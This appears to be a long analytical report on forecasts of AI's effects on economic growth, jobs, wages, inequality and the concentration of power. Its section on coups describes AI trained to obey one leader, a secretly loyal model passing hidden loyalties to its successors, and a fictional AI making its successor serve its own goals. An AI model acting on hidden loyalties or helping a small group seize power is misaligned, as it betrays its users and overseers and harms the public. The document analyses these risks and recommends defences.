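In standard growth theory, the supply of labour limits how fast an economy can grow. A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone usually gets much less than twice the output. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, because the economy can invest part of its output in more machine workers, which produce more output to invest. In the simplest version, growth is

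g = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose the economy invests 30% of its output and 10% of the machines wear out each year. If each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, the economy grows 5% a year. If it produces a dollar, growth is 20%, and at $1.33 it is 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth. If AI also does research that makes machines more productive, A keeps rising and growth accelerates.

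Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this feedback. In the model, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and part of the resulting output pays for more chips. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. They added three obstacles: developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

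The model's early dates are not credible. Its default settings gave 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 60 times what the largest data-centre companies spent on all their capital projects that year. Potlogea and Ho don't know whether investors were missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model leaves out something investors could see.

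GATE assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, and it doesn't model how long firms take to adopt AI. It also leaves out how AI could improve technologies other than AI and chips, and this improvement would make growth faster. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The results are better evidence that very fast growth is possible under ordinary economic assumptions than that it will happen by a particular date.

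Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh spread the same process over a longer period, with full automation taking twenty years in their baseline AGI scenario. Korinek has also modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides and gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

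### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks automating intelligence could accelerate growth, but expects the acceleration to be slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one to invert. Jones calls tasks like this, which hold back everything else, "weak links".

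Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much weak links matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, in this case between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
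|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, even unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than 20% larger. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6, which would make it almost 90% larger. Much of the disagreement between the two models therefore comes from a number that nobody has measured well for AI.

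The same formula also shows why weak links delay an explosion without ruling it out. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles when half the economy is automated, doubles again at 75%, and again at 87.5%. If automation advanced by one percentage point a year, the first doubling would take fifty years and the seventh less than one. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly dispute the argument that slow automation would spread out the gains. They argue that much of the gain comes at the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks. But if people have to keep doing even 5% of the work, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at it.

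Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, assuming that automation speeds up the research that makes further automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes in this simulation become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

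The slow case is closer to explosive growth than its dates suggest. Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the feedback as a single number, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. The number depends heavily on how quickly the share of tasks done by people shrinks. They estimate that this share fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a method they call "heroic", so they can't show whether the economy's number is above or below 1.

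*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the economists' belief in weak links. But both of Jones and Tonetti's cases include weak links of the same strength, and their forecasts differ by decades because machines improve faster in one of them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a compatible result from Tom Davidson and his co-authors, whose model allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

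Jones warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can ruin the whole chain. His example, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a seal failed. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP but could help a criminal attack the financial system.

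### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the economy under different assumptions about AI, which helps separate views about the technology from views about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour.

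Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed their survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them were in the final sample.

Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, similar to LEAP's, for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms didn't have to be using it.

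On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts for annual GDP growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The next table compares each group's overall forecast with its forecast for the rapid scenario.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
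|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is slightly higher than most official and private ones, which are around 2% a year. Rapid progress would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, but annual growth would still be below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. The economists also expected more people to leave the labour force if AI advanced rapidly.

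The survey's respondents most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. But they were much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their median range for growth in 2045–2049 ran from 1% to 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and the same chance of growth above it. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates.

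### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their respondents. They divided the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
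|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation reflects uncertainty that individual economists report. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what AI would do to the economy. The shares for 2050 are similar.

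The economists' probabilities help to explain this result. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of between about 7% and 20%. Since they expected rapid progress to add roughly one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes an overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario varied by far more than that, with the middle half between 2.9% and 4.5%. The sample contained few people who were nearly sure of rapid progress, so the result doesn't show why economists and the AI Futures Project disagree. Cunningham may well be right about published forecasts, which include some by people who expect superintelligence.

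The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could imagine different AI abilities for the same scenario, though the written explanations suggest that this was uncommon. The problem is greater for 2050 because the scenarios end in 2030. If one economist expects AI to level off after that and another expects superintelligence, the calculation would count the difference as a disagreement about economics.

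### Slow adoption or missing statistics

The available figures on adoption and productivity mostly predate this year's AI agents. American workers used generative AI in 3.35% of their working hours in 2024, according to Karger and colleagues' baseline. A similar measure reached 5.7% at the end of 2025. If use keeps growing at that pace, it will pass 10% in 2027, whereas the median economist expected 10.1% in 2030. In the five years to 2025, labour productivity grew by 1.94% a year and total factor productivity by 0.97%, neither of which is unusual.

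AI's effect would have been hard to see in these figures even if every user had benefited. If people used AI for 5.7% of their work and it cut the time needed by a quarter, it would have saved about 1.4% of all working time. Over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

National statistics can also fail to show a change that is already under way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the "productivity J-curve" described by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Reorganising and retraining for a new technology is a form of investment, but the statistics don't count most of it as investment. Suppose a firm assigns five of its 100 employees to redesign its procedures around AI. Its measured productivity falls by 5% because it sells less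 with the same staff, although it is building something valuable. When the new procedures start to work, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity.

Slow adoption, unmeasured investment and weak links can all leave national productivity looking flat, but they should look different inside firms.

| Explanation | What firm-level data should show |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Few working hours involve AI, but the firms that use it heavily are clearly more productive |
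| Unmeasured investment | Heavy users spend a lot on reorganising and training, and their productivity dips, then rises in later years |
| Weak links | AI is in wide use and speeds up many tasks, but total output barely rises even years later |

The low share of working hours spent using AI suggests that slow adoption was the main reason for AI's small effect up to the end of 2025. The experience of Anthropic, perhaps the heaviest user, gives some support to both slow adoption and weak links as explanations. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, but Cotra calculated that this might have taken the equivalent of ten times as much research labour.

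Other firms may find AI less useful than an AI company does, so the best evidence would come from following many ordinary firms for several years after they adopt it. It will take longer to determine AI's effect on productivity from national figures. The median economist expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in the five years to 2030, or by 2.0% if AI progress is rapid. That difference of 0.8 points is only slightly larger than the 0.65 points that information technology arguably added to annual growth in the late 1990s.

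## What forecasts say about jobs, wages and inequality

AI could make a country much richer and still leave many of its workers poorer. Wages depend on how much employers still need people, and that need could fall even as people and machines together produce more.

### How wages could rise and then fall

When AI automates a task, the people who used to do it lose that work. The product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the money they save elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks AI can't do. New tasks also appear, such as checking what AI has written. Wages go up or down depending on which of these effects is strongest.

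Even when AI only helps people do their jobs, the number of jobs depends on demand. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. A call centre with such an assistant needs 13% fewer staff if customers bring no more issues than before, and needs 15% more work to keep everyone.

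An example shows how wages could rise for a long time and then collapse. Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes ten tasks, each a day's work, and competition between employers pushes the wage up to $100 a day. AI then learns the tasks one by one and does each for $20. Suppose customers buy all the extra output at the same price, so everyone AI displaces finds work on the remaining tasks.

| Tasks AI can do | Days of human work per product | Cost of AI per product | Daily wage |
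|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $100 |
| 5 | 5 | $100 | $180 |
| 9 | 1 | $180 | $820 |
| 10 | 0 | $200 | $20 at most |

With nine tasks automated, each worker finishes a product every day, and employers have $820 left to pay for that day's work. Once AI can do the tenth task, nobody will pay a person more than $20 for it. If a new task then appeared that only people could do, and the product still sold for $1,000, the wage would rise to $800.

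The high wages in the third row depend on the last task being a weak link in Jones's sense and on the generous assumption about demand, since output has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. If customers wanted no more of the product, automating five tasks would put half the workforce out of a job, and competition for the remaining work would push wages down long before AI learned the tenth task.

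Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising. Karger and colleagues report that wages also collapse in Korinek's model of very fast growth after AGI, unless governments redistribute income.

### What the economists' survey predicts

Most economists don't expect AI to reach the last row of that table by 2050. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which also produced the growth forecasts in the previous section, the median economist predicted the following for the United States:

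| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | About 4% (2025) | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
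| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,200 | $100,000 |

The low unemployment figures leave out some of the job losses, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Those losses do show up in the share of adults in the labour force, whose annual average was last below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. Part of the forecast decline comes from an ageing population, so Karger and colleagues isolated AI's effect by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one. By 2050 the difference is 4.2% of adults, or roughly ten million jobs.

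Workers' share of output, usually called the *labour share*, can fall while workers' incomes rise. On the economists' forecasts for 2050, workers would get 45% instead of 50% of an economy that rapid AI had made about 25% larger, so their total income would be about 13% higher, while all other income, mostly from owning companies and property, would be about 38% higher. If the labour share fell to 40%, which is what the survey's AI experts expect in the rapid scenario, the larger economy would bring workers no extra income at all. (The AI experts do expect faster growth than the economists.)

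The median household would gain about 7%, less than either group. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions, but they imply that rapid progress would help the wealthy much more than the typical family. The richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in the late 1930s.

The economists were much less sure of these forecasts than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid AI progress, and the pooled forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force. Tens of millions of people would have left work, and the country has never experienced anything similar.

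### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei expects the disruption much sooner. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% in that time.

The economists forecast 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. Part of the gap between their forecast and Amodei's arises because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. If everyone who left the labour force because of rapid AI kept looking for work instead, the economists' forecasts would imply unemployment of about 9%, just below Amodei's range. However, Amodei said only what could happen, without giving a probability, and the economists consider the rapid scenario unlikely.

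Forecasters also disagree about which workers would lose out. The median economist expects white-collar workers' share of the labour force to rise slightly by 2050, from 20.4% to 22%, and to stay about level if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid scenario, manual and industrial work falls from 13% to 8%, while care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. This is surprising because AI has so far improved much faster at office work than at physical work, though the scenario does include capable robots. Superforecasters instead expect white-collar work to shrink to 16%.

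In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) predict that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that 11 million workers, with a range of 6 to 16 million, would have to change occupation. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers affected could move into a growing job with little or no retraining.

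### Young workers in exposed occupations

If Amodei is right, the first sign should be young people having trouble getting office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with workers the same age in less exposed occupations.

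By September 2025, young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after the researchers accounted for changes affecting whole firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies. Employers mostly reduced the number of young workers rather than their pay.

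The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. On a simpler measure, the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mostly because companies hired fewer people, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The gap compares the two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by 11%. Among workers of all ages, employment in exposed occupations had not collapsed.

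Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe the pattern without claiming to have proved that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. With the improved data, the result depends more on how they adjust for each company's overall hiring.

A better test of AI's role is whether the companies that adopt it are the ones that hire fewer young people. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that ran this test. It found a similar decline among young workers, but no link between the decline and a firm's use of generative AI. This is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the early losses, but it is weaker evidence about 2026 because the study predates the most capable AI agents.

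More recently, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found no clear evidence that American graduates had unusual trouble finding work in June, July and August 2026. In a national household survey, their unemployment rate was no higher than in earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

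The American and Danish findings on young workers' employment are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead counts as a loss in the payroll study but isn't unemployed. Young people may therefore be losing access to good careers while still finding work. That would be a smaller harm than Amodei predicted, though a lasting one if they never get the experience that senior jobs require.

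### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of lost office work comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward and compared it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States would have had about 33.4 million such jobs on that trend, but had about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

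The report attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, but it doesn't establish that AI was the cause. Its researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, also seems early for AI to have replaced many office workers.

The estimate also depends on the trend. The shortfall of about 4.5% built up over roughly seven years, so factors unrelated to AI would explain all of it if they slowed white-collar job growth by two thirds of a percentage point a year. Job advertisements provide better evidence of AI's role. In industries that use AI widely, the share of openings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed.

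Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the United States would be far from the unemployment Amodei described. At 10% unemployment, about ten million more people would be out of work than at the early 2025 rate, equal to nearly a third of those white-collar jobs. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labour economist Guy Berger found growing evidence in September 2026 that the job market was recovering. The Straits Times reports that a June review by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. But Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so his forecast could still come true.

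### Call centres and countries that export services

Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because AI can already hold many of the conversations their staff are paid to have. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) estimates that the industry's worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

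Call-centre employment has fallen worldwide, so companies moving call centres from one country to another can't explain the fall. A general slump in office work doesn't explain it well either, because in middle-income countries call-centre employment grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but Revelio Labs did not test whether call centres that use more AI cut more staff.

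The Philippines, which depends heavily on this work, has so far avoided a decline. Its outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers that year. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but even that would require growth of about 4% a year, slightly more than in 2025. These figures cover more than call centres and mostly predate this year's AI, so they are compatible with Revelio's.

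Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI can't be displacing office workers on a large scale if unemployment has kept falling in the Philippines and India. Fortune reports that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. This is weak evidence because the comparison starts during the pandemic, and because losing a tenth of all outsourcing jobs would add only about 0.4 percentage points to unemployment in a labour force of roughly 50 million.

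AI could also increase demand for workers in these countries. Fortune (2026) cites research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is now similarly making it easier to hire people across language barriers. In the wage example, AI increases demand for workers while customers still need people for some of the tasks, but it would stop helping them once it could handle the whole call.

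For poorer countries the greater danger is losing a route to development. Karger and colleagues cite a warning by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and close off the paths that let developing countries grow quickly in the twentieth century. Call centres have given many women and young people their first office jobs. Only 10.8% of those who leave for another job move up to technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

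### Whether redistribution would be enough

If AI raises output but lowers wages, a government could tax the gains and share them out. The survey's version of a universal basic income would pay every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax. Paying about 270 million people would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's GDP.

There would probably be enough money to cover the cost. Under the economists' forecasts for 2050, income that doesn't go to workers would be about $8 trillion a year higher with rapid AI than without it, more than twice what is needed. But $24,000 for a couple is less than a third of the median household's income in 2023, so it would prevent destitution but not replace a professional salary.

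Governments may find it hard to tax the wealth that AI creates. Tax systems commonly tax wages but let companies deduct the cost of automation, which encourages companies to replace workers. As they do, the tax base shrinks. Governments could tax capital more heavily, though investors can move it abroad. The Philippine government would have a harder problem if an American company's AI replaced Filipino call center workers, because it couldn't tax most of the profit.

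In the survey, 72% of economists supported retraining, compared with 37% for the basic income and 14% for a government job guarantee, which 57% of the public wanted. There is good evidence that help of this kind can work. An American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade shortened their unemployment by more than three months on average and raised their total earnings by over $18,000. But those workers were retraining for jobs that existed. In the wage example, retraining helps for as long as people still have a task to move to, and several economists in the survey doubted that it could keep pace with rapid AI progress.

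The dispute is also about what people would lose besides pay. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of compensating people for lost jobs. He would spend some of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He says workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, and a monthly payment doesn't give them that bargaining power.

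Korinek and Megan Juelfs take nearly the opposite view. They argue that society should gradually phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't much value having a job, and replace benefits tied to employment with unconditional ones. Sperling's plan suits a world in which people can still do useful work that AI can't, or that others want a person to do. If AI could do nearly everything, his public jobs would become a way of distributing income, which Korinek and Juelfs's plan would do more openly. But their plan would also make most people depend permanently on payments that a later government could cut. Some forecasters argue that people would by then have lost the political power that comes from being needed.

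## Whether AI will concentrate power in few hands

Rulers and owners have always needed many people to cooperate with them. A president needs soldiers, police officers, judges and tax collectors, and a company's owner needs employees. Any of these people can refuse an order, strike or talk to a journalist, so leaders have to keep most of them content. When hardliners attempted a coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991, it collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

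The argument that AI will concentrate power rests on the premises that AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation leaders need, and that the best AI may belong to a few companies or states. If everyone had AI that replaced those people, each government would depend less on its citizens but would still face rivals with similar AI. If only a few groups had it, one of them might gain power that nobody could check.

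Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use the shift from bronze to iron weapons to illustrate how the need for cooperation affects the distribution of power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

Few people dispute that leaders have needed other people's cooperation in the past. It is less certain whether AI could replace this cooperation, because AI can do some of the work of programmers and analysts but not yet that of soldiers. However, AI would only have to do enough of the work that people who refused to cooperate couldn't stop a leader's plan.

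### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could concentrate power suddenly. In one route, a head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI that obeys the leader personally. Human officials owe loyalty to the law and can refuse an illegal order, but AI trained simply to follow its operator would carry it out. The change could look innocent for years because each replacement might also save money.

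Someone inside an AI company could also gain power by training a model that appears to serve all its users but is secretly loyal to one person. If armies and ministries adopted the model, the copies in each of them would work for that person. Once AI does most of the work of building new models, the secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. *AI 2027* describes a similar case, in which an AI called Agent-4 makes its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4's own goals rather than a human's.

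Exclusive access to advanced AI could also be enough to concentrate power. A few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and their opponents might not know it existed.

Nobody has yet taken power in any of these ways, so the evidence only concerns how likely the necessary conditions are. Exclusive access requires a large lead over rivals, but AI staff who obey a single leader need only be good enough for the job, so that leader could use a model that a dozen companies can match. Competition between AI companies therefore does little to prevent a coup that relies on obedient AI staff. A rule that AI must refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, would do more. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such rules, along with audits for hidden loyalties.

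### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine describe a slower danger that doesn't require a conspiracy. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because more productive citizens pay more tax, and companies treat good employees well because they need them. If AI did the work, neither would gain much by investing in people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) add that governments would also depend less on citizens to provide security and run the legal system.

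Drago and Laine compare this future with *rentier states*, which get their revenue mainly from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing what their people produce. They predict that other governments' budgets will become similar. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

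Oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI would remove that fear, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could detect and defeat nearly any uprising. Their prediction for autocracies therefore depends on AI replacing soldiers and police as well as taxpayers.

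Norway avoided the problem and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that is encouraging for established democracies. In that study, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Political scientists also disagree about how much political harm oil does. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the harm is overwhelmingly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil-producing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the last century. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that democracy in Guyana, a more recent case, faces serious threats but that oil isn't the main cause.

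Andersen and Michael Ross disagree, finding that since about 1980 oil has made dictatorships much less likely to become democracies. They think the change came when governments in developing countries took over the profits that had been going to foreign companies. Their finding is about dictatorships surviving, so it doesn't show that a windfall would destroy a democracy.

Income from AI would also reach governments differently from oil income. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross quotes a definition of a rentier state as one whose income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state and takes only a few people to produce. AI income might meet the last condition, but in the United States much of it would come from domestic customers, and it would go to companies first. The government would have to tax those companies, and they could resist. If Andersen and Ross are right that it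 matters who captures the profits, a government that nationalised its AI companies would resemble an oil dictatorship more than a government that taxed them would.

The comparison with oil states assumes much more automation than most economists expect. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected American workers to receive 45% of output in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, so a government would still benefit from educating them. But every oil state so far has needed human soldiers and officials. If AI could replace them, the fairly mild record of many oil states would be weak evidence that governments relying on AI would be mild too.

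### Forecasts of democratic backsliding

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of the ten, China and Russia, are authoritarian now on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and the median expert and the median superforecaster expected roughly the same number then. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four would be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five would be.

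These odds look small, but they imply a considerable risk for each country. If each of the eight democracies independently had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 25% chance that at least two would do so and a 6% chance that at least three would. The sharp drop from two countries to three suggests the experts weren't expecting AI to topple many democracies at once, since a shared cause would make a third case much more likely after two.

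The institute published a typical number for the overall forecast but the odds of an unusually bad result for the rapid one, so the difference between them doesn't measure AI's effect. The test is also demanding, because "authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories and a country could lose much of its democracy without falling that far.

Democracy indexes disagree about the current state of democracy. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes a stabilisation after eight years of decline, with the United States as a "glaring exception". V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, up from 42, according to Democracy Without Borders. The countries added include the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, three of the eight democracies in the LEAP question.

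### How far ahead the leaders are

One measure of the leading companies' advantage is how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a figure for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another hacking estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures.

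| What the comparison covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, August 2026 (UK institute) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, December 2026 | 93 days |
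| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

The gap isn't clearly closing, since Epoch AI earlier measured it at three months. The larger gap on private questions suggests that developers of open models tune them to well-known tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap. But even ten months would be a short lead in most industries.

Published comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that trails the released version by four months is really seven months behind. The announcements that prompted Raschka's comparison show why such a lead matters. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and kept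 their methods secret. They had good reasons to do so, but the case shows that two companies can learn something important about the world's computers before almost anyone else.

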